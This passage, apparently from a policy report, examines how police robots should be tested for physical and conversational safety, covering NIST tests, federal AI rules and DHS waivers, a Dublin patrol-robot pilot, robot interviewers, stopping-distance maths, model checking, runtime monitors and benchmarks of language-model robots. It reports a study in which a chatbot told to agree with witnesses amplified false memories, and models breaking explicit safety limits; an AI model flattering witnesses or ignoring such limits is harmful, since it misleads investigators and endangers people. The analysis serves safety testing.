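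Police forces can use the same tests to check their own operators. A typical training set has ten tests of five or ten minutes each, and scores the trainee's rate of success as a percentage of that of the developer's expert. NIST suggests, as an example, calling anyone below 40% a novice and anyone at 80% or above an expert. It also warns that these skills are "very perishable". A force could require a recent score above some minimum before anyone drives a robot near people. This would address the risk from unskilled operators, which improvements to the robot will not remove.

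Safety is one of ten headings in NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots*, alongside others such as mobility, endurance and radio communications. But speed, distance and completed tasks measure capability. A buyer who asks for good mobility and dexterity scores will learn that a robot can climb stairs and turn a door handle, and little about what it does to a person in its way.

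A force can learn more by trying the robot in its own exercises. The bomb squad of the Western Australia Police Force bought a Spot in 2022 after comparing bids from several suppliers. According to CJTTEC, the robot then fell over because of problems with its leg joints, and the squad sent it back to Boston Dynamics for repairs. In exercises alongside a tracked robot, Spot moved well, but it was less precise than the tracked robot and its autonomous functions sometimes did not work properly. The squad now plans to use it mainly to scout and to open doors for more reliable robots. The squad learned most of this after paying for the robot, but a buyer could make payment conditional on a similar trial.

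### A proposed minimum for physical safety

The Policing Project, a police reform group at New York University's law school, has proposed requiring physical safety tests for police robots. The *Accountability* section of *Police Robots*, the group's template for laws on police ground robots and drones, calls for a government agency or standards organisation to set minimum physical safety thresholds for robots that work close to people, such as on a public street. An independent body would test robots against these thresholds, and makers would have to supply data to support any safety claims in their advertising.

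Independent testing matters because most public claims about police robots come from the companies that sell them. Under the Policing Project's proposal, the maker of Hangzhou's traffic robots would have to show the data behind its accuracy claim, and someone outside the company would measure how the robots behave around pedestrians.

The group does not propose any numbers. A threshold for a robot dog might limit how hard it can push against a person's leg, and one for a patrol robot might set the distance in which it must stop when a child steps in front of it. Choosing these numbers is a separate and difficult problem, since the force that bruises a healthy officer may break an elderly person's hip. The framework is useful because it gives someone the job of choosing them, which the New York policy does not.

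The framework also recommends that people decide where a police robot goes and how it interacts with others, and that the system log their commands automatically. The robot may still avoid obstacles by itself. This division is practical because it lets a legged robot's software place the feet. After an accident, investigators could use the log to help work out whether the operator ordered the movement or the software produced it.

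Under the framework, state attorneys general, inspectors general or similar officials would routinely audit whether police follow the law and their own policies. Audits can only compare practice with existing rules, so they would do little for physical safety until someone had set the thresholds. The framework also lists what police should disclose about each deployment, including the purpose, the type of incident, the data collected and the outcome, with any enforcement action, but it omits injuries, falls and near misses. A legislature that copies the template should add them.

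### Federal rules on AI, and whether they cover a remote-controlled robot

Federal agencies such as ICE must also follow the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21, which does not bind city police. It sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, health or safety. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including the physical movement of robots or their arms where it could cause significant injury.

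The memorandum applies only to the functions of a system that rely on AI, so it probably doesn't cover every robot in this report that a federal agency might use around people. Its definition of AI leaves out systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". A tracked bomb-disposal robot that turns left when its operator pushes the joystick left is probably outside the memorandum altogether, even if it is heavy enough to break a person's leg.

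A robot dog is harder to classify. If its developers trained the walking software by reinforcement learning, the software counts as AI, because the memorandum names that method. If engineers wrote all the balancing rules by hand, it probably doesn't. An agency could therefore have to test one robot but not another that looks the same, weighs the same and falls down the same stairs. A robot with a human operator can still count as AI, because the definition includes systems that are not autonomous. An agency might argue that the operator's command, not the software, is the principal basis for each movement, but that argument is weak for a fall, because no operator commands the robot to misplace its foot.

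Before deploying a covered robot, the agency must run tests that reflect what it expects to happen in real use. If it can't see the source code, it must test another way, such as by observing the outputs. It must also write an impact assessment, have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not work on the development, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk. Operators need training, and the AI should have a fail-safe where practicable. These duties go well beyond New York's policy, but they were written for AI of every kind, including software that screens visa applications. The memorandum sets no limit on force or speed and no minimum number of trials, and the impact assessment concentrates on privacy, civil rights, data and cost.

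Agencies can avoid these duties in several ways. For example, an official can determine in writing that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, did this in 2026 for an identity app used by travellers. The department's public inventory gave no reason for the change and no longer included the risk management details it had previously listed. If DHS treated a robot the same way, outsiders could not check whether anyone had tested its stopping distance.

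Pilot programmes are also exempt if they are small and short and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. Where possible, people who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in or out. A neighbour separated from a robot by a thin wall cannot opt out the way a chatbot user can, so a pilot with a physical robot arguably needs the safeguards more than most.

The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after determining in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, recertify it every year, and must normally publish a summary.

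DHS added a broader waiver to its AI rules, Directive 139-08, in September 2026. The department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement of the directive, including its list of prohibited uses, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The officer must consult relevant officials and record the technical and operational reasons, and the waiver may not override law, regulation or government-wide policy. DHS says the directive as a whole is meant to advance innovation while managing risks to safety and rights.

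There is a reasonable case for letting officials waive some reviews. Suppose a software update stops a robot dog from slipping on wet tiles, but the agency's procedures require a three-month review before anyone can install it. A waiver would let officials install the update sooner instead of leaving the more dangerous version in use.

Critics object that the waiver power has too few checks. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He pointed out that the waiver never expires and requires no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and no notice to Congress or the public. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argued that a competent AI officer could always write a justification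 explaining away any conflict with other policies.

The critics are right about the DHS waiver's design, since an expiry date and a public notice would be little burden on the department and would still allow the quick repair. But the waiver affects a robot's safety tests less than its wording suggests, at least in ordinary federal policing. M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so the DHS waiver cannot cancel the tests it requires. An official who wanted to skip them would have to use the memorandum's own waiver, which requires annual renewal and a public summary. M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, but the DHS directive does, so a DHS waiver for those systems would not conflict with the memorandum's minimum requirements.

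The same revision also changed when DHS requires human oversight. DHS used to require it for any AI that affected safety or rights, and for AI used in significant decisions. MeriTalk reports that DHS now requires it when the use is high-impact. A decision that a robot is not high-impact could therefore exempt it from both mandatory testing and mandatory human oversight.

### The patrol robot in Dublin, Ohio

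Dublin, Ohio, put a patrol robot in a public car park on 25 July 2025 and withdrew it on 12 May 2026. The robot, which the city called DubBot, was a K5 made by the Californian company Knightscope. Landymore, a reporter for the online magazine Futurism, writes that it is about 1.5 metres tall, weighs roughly 180 kilograms and rolls on two wheels.

Fox News' *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen* reports that Dublin had planned to spend $238,440 on two robots over two years. The second robot was meant for a park but never went into service, partly because the site lacked suitable infrastructure. *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (Vugrincic, 2026) reports that Dublin paid $128,080 for the first year and expects $60,532 back from Knightscope. That leaves a cost of $67,548, or about $230 for each day of the pilot.

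In nearly ten months, the robot identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests. A city spokeswoman said it "did not fully meet our operational needs". This is a weak measure even of its usefulness, because a robot that deterred every thief would also have led to no arrests. According to Fox News, the city collected no other performance figures because the pilot was meant to test the robot before any expansion, which is a strange reason because a pilot is the best time to collect them.

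The pilot provided even less evidence about safety. The car park had a sign asking drivers to yield to the robot, so safety depended partly on drivers noticing it. Before the pilot began, police could have spent an afternoon testing how the robot responded when a child-sized dummy slid out from between two parked vehicles.

Even if the robot had patrolled on all 291 days of the pilot and injured nobody, that record would have proved little about its safety. A robot that injures someone once every 97 days on average would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 291 days without an injury. The clean record would therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates worse than nearly four injuries a year. No city would accept four injuries a year from a robot in a car park. The record would also provide almost no evidence about safety in the park where the second robot was supposed to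 go, with its dogs, toddlers and cyclists.

Salem, Oregon, had a similar problem with a three-month pilot of three robots in a downtown car park. A police sergeant said that complaints about the car park had fallen sharply since the pilot ended, but it was unclear whether traffic-calming measures were the reason, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution Is Short Circuiting*. Complaint counts also do not measure how safely the robots moved.

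Both cities would have learned more from near misses, because they happen much more often than injuries. If Dublin had logged 30 near misses, 20 of them at the foot of the same ramp, it could have kept the robot away from that ramp within weeks. To compare its figures with another city's, Dublin would also have needed to know how many hours the robot spent moving and roughly how many people passed within a couple of metres of it.

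## What must be tested when a robot questions or negotiates with someone?

A robot that police send to talk to someone has to get that person to listen, answer and often do something, such as put down a knife, whereas a patrol robot in a car park mainly has to stay out of people's way. Testers therefore need to find out whether people understand the robot and how they react to it. Most of the available evidence comes from psychology experiments rather than engineering tests.

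### Negotiating, giving orders and interviewing

In a siege, a negotiator can speak and listen from behind cover through a tactical robot's loudspeaker and microphone. But CJTTEC warns that some robot dogs have no two-way communication, so the operator cannot answer a victim or suspect, and that robots lack the human connection an officer can form. Robots also take time to set up, when a negotiator could already be talking through the door or by phone.

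It is hard to find evidence on whether people respond differently when a negotiator speaks through a robot instead of by phone. They may not trust the robot. Dallas police sent in a robot carrying explosives in 2016 after negotiations failed, so a gunman who remembers the case may think a talking robot is a bomb.

Police can also use a robot's loudspeaker just to give orders, as the Łódź police can with their robot dog. This is simpler than negotiating, but if nobody is listening for a reply, officers may not realise that someone has misunderstood an order.

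Interviewing witnesses by robot is still experimental. Police in Starkville, Mississippi, were already interested in 2013, according to Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* (2013). One officer hoped a robot certified for forensic interviews could save children from travelling to a specialist.

### Do robots mislead witnesses less than people do?

Interviewers can change what a witness remembers. If a detective asks about "the gun" when the robber had a knife, some witnesses will later remember a gun. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. It can affect physical safety, because officers who wrongly believe a suspect has a gun will approach him differently.

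Bethel, Eakin and colleagues (2013), in *Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers*, tested whether false details mislead eyewitnesses less when a robot asks the questions. They showed 101 people a slideshow of a man stealing money and a calculator while pretending to fix a chair. The participants then played a trivia game with NAO, a small humanoid robot. Next, either a person or NAO interviewed each participant from the same script, with or without false details about the theft. After more trivia, the participants took a written memory test.

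Witnesses who heard false details from a human interviewer recalled the crime less accurately than witnesses who heard none, a large difference of 0.83 standard deviations. When a robot interviewer gave the same false details, the difference was not statistically significant.

The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Each comparison involved about 48 people. A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the robot's effect at about 0.1 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.7, so the robot may have misled people considerably without the experiment detecting it. By the same calculation, the difference between the human's and the robot's effects is not quite statistically significant (p is about 0.08).

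The robot didn't choose its own words either. A hidden person controlled it, which researchers call a Wizard of Oz set-up.

*Reducing social demands in child eyewitness memory using robot interviewers* (Buchanan, 2017) offers a possible explanation for why, in an earlier study, false details impaired children's memory when they came from a human interviewer but not from a robot. Both interviewers were supposed to follow an established protocol. Buchanan analysed the interviews and found that the human asked more questions, gave more encouragement and brought in prior knowledge, which broke a rule of the protocol. The robot may have done better because it kept to the script. If so, police could get some of the benefit by training human interviewers better, and could lose it by giving the robot chattier software.

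*Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* (2023), however, found no advantage for robots. In its two experiments, with 120 participants in total, a robot gave people some wrong information before a memory test. The robot influenced them as much as humans did, and 77% of the wrong words became false memories. Warnings from the robot that it might be wrong did not prevent this. The experiments used neutral words rather than a crime, so it is unclear which result would hold in a police interview. Until someone tests that, police should assume a robot can mislead a witness.

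### What the interviews with children found

*Using Robots to Interview Children About Bullying* (Bethel, Henkel and colleagues, 2016) compared what 30 children aged 8 to 12 told a robot with what another 30 told a human. Nine of the 60 said that someone had bullied them in the past month. The researchers found few significant differences between the groups, although children were more likely to tell the robot that other pupils were teased about their looks. Because the children were asked many questions, one such difference could easily be due to chance.

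*User expectations of privacy in robot assisted therapy* (Henkel, Baugus and colleagues, 2019) reports on a larger project that followed in 2017, in which robots conducted 75 of 142 interviews with children aged 8 to 17. Two researchers in another room controlled each interview. One chose the next line of the script, and the other typed in details that the child had mentioned. Human interviewers read their lines from a hidden teleprompter, which makes the comparison with robots fairer than if they had chatted freely.

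The 2019 paper reports what the children thought of their interviewers and leaves what the children disclosed for later publication. About 14% of those who talked to a robot said it did not understand how they felt, compared with under 2% of those who talked to a human. About 19% said the robot would protect their privacy, compared with 7% for human interviewers, even though the researchers had told every child that they were recording the session.

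This trust could make children more open, but Mother Jones' *Kids Are Especially Tough to Interview About Abuse. Are Robots the Solution?* (2020) raises the concern that they may not realise the robot will share their secrets with hidden investigators. One child in the 2017 interviews stopped talking, unsure where the information was going.

British researchers found that children will at least take a robot interviewer seriously. In *Robot-Mediated Interviews* (Wood, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2013), a child-sized robot called KASPAR and a human each interviewed 21 children aged 7 to 9 about a school event. London's Metropolitan Police advised on the design. The children behaved much the same with both interviewers. In another of Wood's studies, a senior educational psychologist used the robot to interview ten children about a video, which is closer to how a professional might use it.

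All these participants were volunteers, and none was under arrest. Most of the robots followed a script or had a human operator. The children in the bullying interviews sat opposite a robot in a chair, so police cannot learn from them how a frightened man reacts when a robot walks towards him.

### Robots that choose their own words

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have used a robot run by a large language model to question witnesses or suspects. The closest studies involve other kinds of interview. *Alleviating Interview Stress* (2026), for example, used a NAO robot to hold mock job interviews. A language model app supplied the words through a speaker behind the robot, while an experimenter triggered the robot's movements by hand.

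Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, studied a voice-only interviewer with 15 students. They told the model to ask one question at a time, but 66 of the 230 turns that contained a question had two or more. Students often answered the first question and forgot the rest. The software also mistook pauses for the end of an answer and interrupted people. The model dates from June 2025, so a newer one may do better. The researchers also had no way to step in once an interview had started, which a better model would not fix.

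Interruptions in an interview reduce the information a person gives. They could also anger an armed man, and giving him two orders in one sentence could lead him to obey only the first.

A chatbot that agrees with witnesses can also distort their memories. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a video of an armed robbery. Some then answered questions from an "AI police chatbot", including five that contained false details. The researchers had told the chatbot to agree with the witness and reinforce the answers. These witnesses developed false memories of 36% of the false details on average, compared with 27% for a scripted chatbot, 22% for a written survey and 11% for people who had not been misled. A week later, the witnesses questioned by the agreeable chatbot still had false memories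 of about 37% of the details.

The experiment suggests a useful test in which actors give a robot wrong answers and testers count how often it praises or elaborates on them. The experiment doesn't show what a model would do with neutral instructions.

### How a conversation leads to an injury

Suppose a negotiator speaks through a robot to a man barricaded in a flat with a knife, and says, "Don't come to the door." The robot's motors drown out the first word, so the man hears "come to the door". He walks out holding the knife, towards four officers on the stairs, and one of them shoots him. The robot's loudspeaker contributed to his death even though the robot never touched him.

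Fear of the robot can also lead to injury. According to CJTTEC, police robot dogs weigh about 17 to 45 kilograms and can run at up to three metres a second. A person who sees one coming may jump from a window or attack it. The negotiator may be promising to keep back while the robot's driver moves it closer for a better view.

A successful conversation can be dangerous too. Suppose the negotiator persuades the man to put his knife in the robot's gripper. As he reaches out, the driver turns the robot slightly to keep his face on camera, and the arm traps his fingers. Both officers have acted reasonably, but the negotiator has invited a person within reach of a machine that someone else is moving. Police could prevent this by requiring the driver to hold the robot still until the negotiator confirms that the man has stepped back, and they should rehearse this procedure under pressure.

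### What a test should measure

Testers should judge whether people understand an order by what they do, because someone who misheard it may still say he understood. They could give orders through the robot in a noisy hallway and record how each volunteer responds. The volunteers should include people with poor hearing and people who speak little of the local language. If people understand 95% of orders and their mistakes are independent, they will understand ten in a row only about 60% of the time. Testers should distinguish harmless confusion from cases where a volunteer does the opposite of what the officer wanted.

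Distress is harder to measure, and for now this requires both human observers and questions to the volunteers afterwards. In *Robot-Led Vision Language Model Wellbeing Assessment of Children*, Abbasi, Dogan and colleagues (2025) had an AI model assess what 36 children had told a NAO robot. In one version of the test, the model found only 70 of the 252 signs that a psychologist had marked as present (about 28%). The model was small and open-source, and current ones may be better, but police would need evidence of that before relying on software to notice that someone is about to panic. Observers should also compare distress when police use the robot with distress when they use a phone or send an officer to the door, since a siege is distressing in any case.

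A camera above the room can record the distance between the robot and the person throughout the conversation, and which of them moved closer. People may step closer because they cannot hear the robot, in which case a louder speaker would be a cheap safety improvement.

Testers should measure stopping time from when the person reaches out or shouts "stop", rather than from when the operator presses the button, so that it includes the time the operator takes to notice. An operator who is also listening to the negotiation may be slower than one who is only watching the robot.

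Finally, testers should measure how long it takes to hand the conversation to a human, or to a different human if a negotiator is already speaking. They should cut the sound in the middle of a sentence and check that the robot stays still until someone restores contact, perhaps by phone. Significant malfunctions happen even in calm conditions, as in a session of the 2017 interviews with children.

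### Trials with volunteers

These measurements require people to face a robot that may frighten or hurt them, so an ethics committee independent of the test team should review the plan first. University committees approved both the Mississippi and the British interviews with children.

The procedure in the bullying interviews is a good starting point. Parents and children signed consent forms for the recordings. A researcher watched each interview remotely, and if a child became visibly upset, she interrupted, offered a break and repeated that taking part was voluntary. The parent then received a list of psychological services, even if the child wanted to continue. These precautions mattered because a local 12-year-old had died by suicide linked to bullying about a month before the first interviews, and several participants had been her classmates.

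If the robot moves during a trial, the committee should also check how close it will come to people, who can stop it and what medical help is nearby. Volunteers need a word that ends the scene at once, and it should be one they wouldn't shout while acting. Testers should not recruit people in custody, who may feel unable to refuse. Junior officers can feel similar pressure when their commander asks for volunteers.

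Realistic trials may require some deception. The children in the British study did not know that a person was controlling KASPAR until afterwards, when the researchers explained how it worked and let them try the controls. A committee has to decide whether the deception is necessary and whether learning about it later could upset anyone.

### Telling people that a human is speaking

The Policing Project would not allow that secret in real use. Under its framework, only human operators should hold two-way conversations through a police robot, and they should begin by identifying themselves and their agency. General announcements in an emergency are exempt. A robot that used a language model to question a witness would break the rule on conversations even if an officer were watching.

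Telling people that an officer is listening lets them decide what to tell the police, and makes a child less likely to mistake the robot for a friend who keeps secrets. It is also safer, because a man who thinks he is dealing with a machine may see no point in bargaining with it, or may attack it, believing nobody will respond.

The officer could say, "I'm Anna, a police negotiator, and I'm talking to you through this robot." This takes a few seconds without giving a full name, so it seems to address possible police objections that a full name might expose the officer to reprisals or that an introduction wastes time when someone is bleeding. A short warning to get out of the way would count as an announcement anyway.

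Telling witnesses that a detective is listening might remove the benefit of using a robot. If children speak freely because they think no person is judging them, they may say less once they know. But if they aren't told, the extra information depends on misleading them. Selma Sabanovic, a roboticist at Indiana University, raised the wider danger when she asked, "How would you design a robot to elicit the kind of information you want?"

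Researchers could measure the drawbacks of disclosure by telling only half the volunteers at the start that a human is speaking, then comparing how much the two groups say, how accurate their statements are and how close they come to the robot.

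## How can testers show that a robot will obey its rules?

Before police send a robot dog into a barricaded flat, they might tell it to stay at least 1 metre from any person. This is a rule-based constraint, an explicit limit on what the robot may do. Officers would understand the rule, but engineers could not test it yet because it does not specify who counts as a person, where the metre is measured from, or what the robot should do if someone walks up to it.

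### Making the rule precise

The specification should count children, a man lying under a blanket and a hand reaching round a door as people, just as it counts an adult standing in a doorway. A detector trained mainly on pictures of standing adults may miss the first three. The specification should leave out people on the far side of a solid barrier, such as the neighbour behind the thin wall, because the robot cannot reach her even if she is only 60 centimetres away.

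Engineers also have to choose where on the robot to measure distance from. If the software measures from the centre of the body, and the arm reaches 1.3 metres from that point, the gripper could touch someone whose distance the software classifies as safe. It is safer to measure the shortest gap between any part of the robot, including the arm, and any part of the person.

No robot can keep the rule literally, because people move. The man can walk up to a robot that is standing still, and a robot that always backs away from him may fall down the stairs. A robot can instead keep a rule to stay still whenever a person is within 1 metre. But an officer standing beside it in a doorway would then trap it, so engineers might let it move slowly away from the person if the path behind it is clear.

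Exceptions to the rules need the same care. Officers may have to override the normal rule to walk the robot past a colleague in a narrow hallway. The specification could allow this only while the operator holds down a button and the robot moves very slowly. Testers should try each exception separately, since people are closest to the robot when the normal rule is off.

The finished rule, with the override but without the creeping exception, might read: "Whenever any part of a person is within 1 metre of any part of the robot, with no solid barrier between them, the robot stays still unless the operator is holding the override button." Testers can check this with a ceiling camera and a clock.

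Testers should set the required distance before they see the results. Otherwise, a team whose robot keeps stopping at 80 centimetres might set the limit at 80 centimetres to match. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated safety tests for robots, takes its limits from physical references, safety standards, hardware limits or earlier benchmarks, and never from the behaviour of the robot under test.

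The benchmark also records by how much a robot meets or breaks each limit. This is useful because a robot that always stops 1.01 metres away and one that always stops 1.4 metres away would both pass, but a slightly worn brake could make the first one fail.

### How early the robot must brake

A robot that starts to brake when a person is 1 metre away will stop too late. It keeps moving at full speed while its software detects the person and orders a stop, and then needs more distance to brake. The total is:

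stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Suppose the robot dog walks at 1.6 metres a second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and slows by 3 metres a second every second. It travels 0.48 metres before it starts to brake and 0.43 metres while braking, about 0.9 metres in all. If its sensors can overestimate the distance to a person by 0.2 metres, it must begin to stop at a measured distance of about 2.1 metres (1 + 0.9 + 0.2) to stay at least 1 metre away.

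This trigger distance changes a great deal with the conditions:

| Conditions | Travel before braking | Travel while braking | Trigger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking at 1.6 m/s towards a person who stands still | 0.48 m | 0.43 m | 2.1 m |
| The same, with a reaction time of 0.7 s | 1.12 m | 0.43 m | 2.7 m |
| The same as the first row, on a wet floor that cuts braking to 1 m/s² | 0.48 m | 1.28 m | 3.0 m |
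| The same as the first row, but the person walks towards the robot at 1.4 m/s | 0.48 m | 0.43 m | 3.3 m |
| Walking at 0.5 m/s towards a person who stands still | 0.15 m | 0.04 m | 1.4 m |

In the fourth row, the robot needs 0.83 seconds to stop, and the person covers almost 1.2 metres in that time. A team that tested only with stationary dummies would set the trigger at 2.1 metres, and the robot would break the rule whenever someone hurried towards it.

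A trigger distance of 3.3 metres would make the robot almost useless in a small flat, because it would keep stopping for people across the room. Slowing the robot down helps more than almost any other change. At 0.5 metres a second, it could start braking about 2 metres from a person walking towards it and still obey the rule.

Testers should base the calculation on the slowest reaction they measure and the weakest braking on any floor the robot may cross, because a robot that stops in time on average can still hit someone. They should also use the largest sensor error they measure. If 0.2 metres is only the standard deviation of the error, and the errors follow a bell curve around zero, about 16% of readings will overestimate the distance by more than 0.2 metres. Legged robots need particular care because braking hard on a staircase may tip them over.

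### What a proof covers

Engineers can sometimes prove that a robot's decision logic will never lead it to break a given rule. One method is model checking. Engineers write a simplified description of the robot and its surroundings, called the model, and a program checks every state the model allows to see whether any breaks the rule.

For the robot dog, a very small description might record whether the nearest person is beyond 2.1 metres, between 1 and 2.1 metres, or within 1 metre. It might also record whether the robot is moving, whether its radio link works, whether the operator is pressing the override button, and whether the robot's software has the override switched on. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 possible states. The program starts from a safe state, follows every possible next step, and checks each state it reaches.

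The checker might find that the robot can keep moving next to an officer with nobody in control. Suppose the operator presses the override to walk the robot past the officer, and the radio link fails. The operator lets go of the button, but the software keeps the last command it received, so the robot goes on moving. Testers could easily miss this because the link has to fail during the few seconds when someone is using the override. Once the checker has found the fault, engineers can make the override lapse whenever the link fails, then run the search again.

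If the second search finds no violation, the engineers have a proof, but it assumes that the robot can stop within the distance they calculated and that nobody approaches faster than they allowed for. Most importantly, it assumes that the robot detects the person. If the engineers add to the description whether the camera has detected the person, the checker will quickly find a violation in which the camera misses the person and the robot walks into them. Changing the decision rules cannot remove this violation, because the rules have no input showing that a person is there.

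The same assumption appears in *VASO* (2026), which writes rules for a ground robot in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. One rule requires that whenever the robot observes people, its next action is to stop. Because the rule applies only to people the robot observes, the robot can follow it perfectly while driving over someone its camera has missed. If the detector misses a person in one of every 1,000 approaches, the robot will fail to stop that often even if its decision rules are flawless.

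*VASO* also includes a progress rule that requires the robot to eventually move again once people and obstacles are out of view. Safety rules need to be paired with a rule like this, because a robot that never moved would pass all of them. The researchers checked the general rules against 400 plans. That is good evidence about the plans, but not about how the robot carries them out, since a robot with a safe plan can still slip on a wet tile.

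Model checking becomes harder as the description grows. Adding 30 yes-or-no items to the 48 states produces more than 50 billion states. Engineers can also use theorem proving, in which they construct a mathematical proof with the help of software. This suits the stopping-distance formula, which has to hold for every speed up to the limit, not just the speeds tested.

In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends both methods for military robots but warns that they need expensive specialists, can take too much computing power on large systems, and may not suit behaviour that depends on complex physical interactions. The department therefore treats a proof as evidence to be used alongside test results in an assurance case. For the robot dog, a proof could replace thousands of tests of the override button, but testers would still need to run all the tests with a man under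 a blanket.

### Monitors and emergency stops

A runtime monitor can help when some of the proof's assumptions turn out to be false. For the 1-metre rule, it could use a laser scanner to measure the distance to the nearest solid object and brake the robot at the trigger distance, whatever the main software has ordered. Like the load carrier's monitor, it doesn't have to recognise people, so it would stop the robot for a man under a blanket.

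The drawback is that the robot will also stop for chairs. In a furnished flat, it might hardly move, and a frustrated operator might switch the monitor off. Engineers could instead have the monitor limit the robot to 0.5 metres a second near any object the main software has not identified, and stop it only at a shorter distance. This monitor would be less strict, but operators would be more likely to leave it on.

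Another design puts a filter between the software that proposes movements and the motors that carry them out. If the software proposes "forward 2 metres", the filter predicts where the robot will be at each moment and blocks the command if the robot would come too close to someone. The filter can be small enough for model checking even when the software is far too large. However, the filter can approve a dangerous movement if its estimate of people's positions is wrong.

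Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, point out that screening a robot's instructions for harmful language does not show whether the resulting movement is physically safe. "Bring me the bag by the door" is a harmless sentence, but the robot may have to push past a child to obey it. They recommend checking each proposed action against physical limits, with hardware that can block a dangerous command.

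Failure path testing works for monitors too. Engineers can freeze the robot's main software, give it a false map or order it to walk at full speed towards a dummy, and count how often the monitor stops it in time. If they unplug the laser scanner, the robot should stop rather than treat the missing signal as an empty room. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly the hardware safeguards respond and how often the robot recovers safely after engineers cause a fault.

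The monitor should have its own sensor, processor and power supply where possible. If it shares a camera with the robot, a splash of mud could disable both. An attacker could also cause such a failure on purpose. Feng and colleagues note that a deliberate laser pulse can produce the same sensor error as an unlucky reflection.

An emergency stop lets a person halt the robot, but it isn't enough by itself to enforce a 1-metre rule. If the operator takes one second to notice the danger and press the button, the robot will travel 1.6 metres before it starts braking and about 2 metres before it stops. Any delay in the radio link adds to this distance.

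Testers also need to check what the stop button does. A legged robot collapses when it loses power, so it may be better for a robot dog to crouch before switching off its motors. A stop command sent by radio can't reach the robot if the link has failed, so engineers can instead send a regular signal to continue and have the robot stop when the signal ends. Testers can jam the link while the robot is in the middle of a staircase to find out whether stopping there is safer than carrying on to the landing.

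### Robots run by learned models

In some newer robots, a learned AI model interprets spoken or written instructions and plans the work. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER models, for example, monitor the scene and plan the steps, while other software controls the movements. That software may be a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the newest model directed a Spot robot dog to fetch a snack.

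Engineers can now give such a model its rules in ordinary English by putting a list of them, called a "constitution", in its prompt. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) notes that roboticists said in 2009 that they could not build the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics into a machine because the laws were in English. It is now easy to write a rule, but harder to find out whether the model will follow it.

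The same work introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests whether AI models understand physical safety. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the score is the share of cases in which a model agrees with people about what is safe. When the researchers used software to revise one computer-generated constitution, agreement rose from 68.7% to 80.6%. This is a large improvement for a change of wording, but the model still disagreed with people in almost one case in five.

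*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts. One part has 319 written scenarios from American hospital records. In one scenario, a three-year-old takes a pill from his grandmother's pill case, and the robot's proposed action is to tell the grandmother. The model has to choose the most likely injury, judge its severity, and decide whether the action would help.

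GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, three leading models at the time, correctly identified the type of injury in an average of 92.3% of cases. The best score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. The second result is more worrying for robots, because a model that recognises a danger may still choose a movement that makes it worse.

Another part uses 287 short AI-generated videos of accidents about to happen. The model has to find the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by about 0.75 seconds on average, and was within half a second in 56% of the videos. A robot moving at 1.6 metres a second travels 1.2 metres in 0.75 seconds, which is more than the distance in the rule. The comparison is rough, because some of the errors were early and therefore safer, but it shows how little delay the rule allows.

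The part closest to the 1-metre rule tests whether models obey explicit limits. For each of 164 images, the model receives a rule about its robot's body, such as a maximum weight for each arm, and has to point to the objects it may handle. Pointing to even one forbidden object counts as a violation. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%, which is a strong reason not to use a model's understanding of a rule as the only protection.

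The researchers also found that smaller, faster models generally did worse than large ones, but a robot often needs a small model that can run onboard without delay. Giving a model more time to reason usually reduced violations, but a moving robot cannot always wait. Training a robotics model on just 200 further examples brought its violation rate below that of every major model tested. This is promising, but the examples came from the same process as the test, so the improvement may be smaller in situations unlike those in the test.

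### Newer models and tests

These scores are from September 2025, and newer models are probably better. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* reports that a later DeepMind model improved on Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% on written injury scenarios and 10% on videos. These gains are modest, and the source is weak because it is a vendor's blog post.

The evidence for Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, is more relevant to the 1-metre rule. Hansen and Xu report that it beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In a demonstration, it also stopped a humanoid robot when a person was close and resumed work only when the area was clear. These are the developer's own results, and a successful demonstration does not show how often the model would fail to stop the robot.

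The model's timing is still a concern. On a test of finding the moment when something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it scored 91.3% and was wrong by 0.96 seconds on average. A similar delay would carry the robot dog about 1.5 metres, although the test did not involve keeping away from people.

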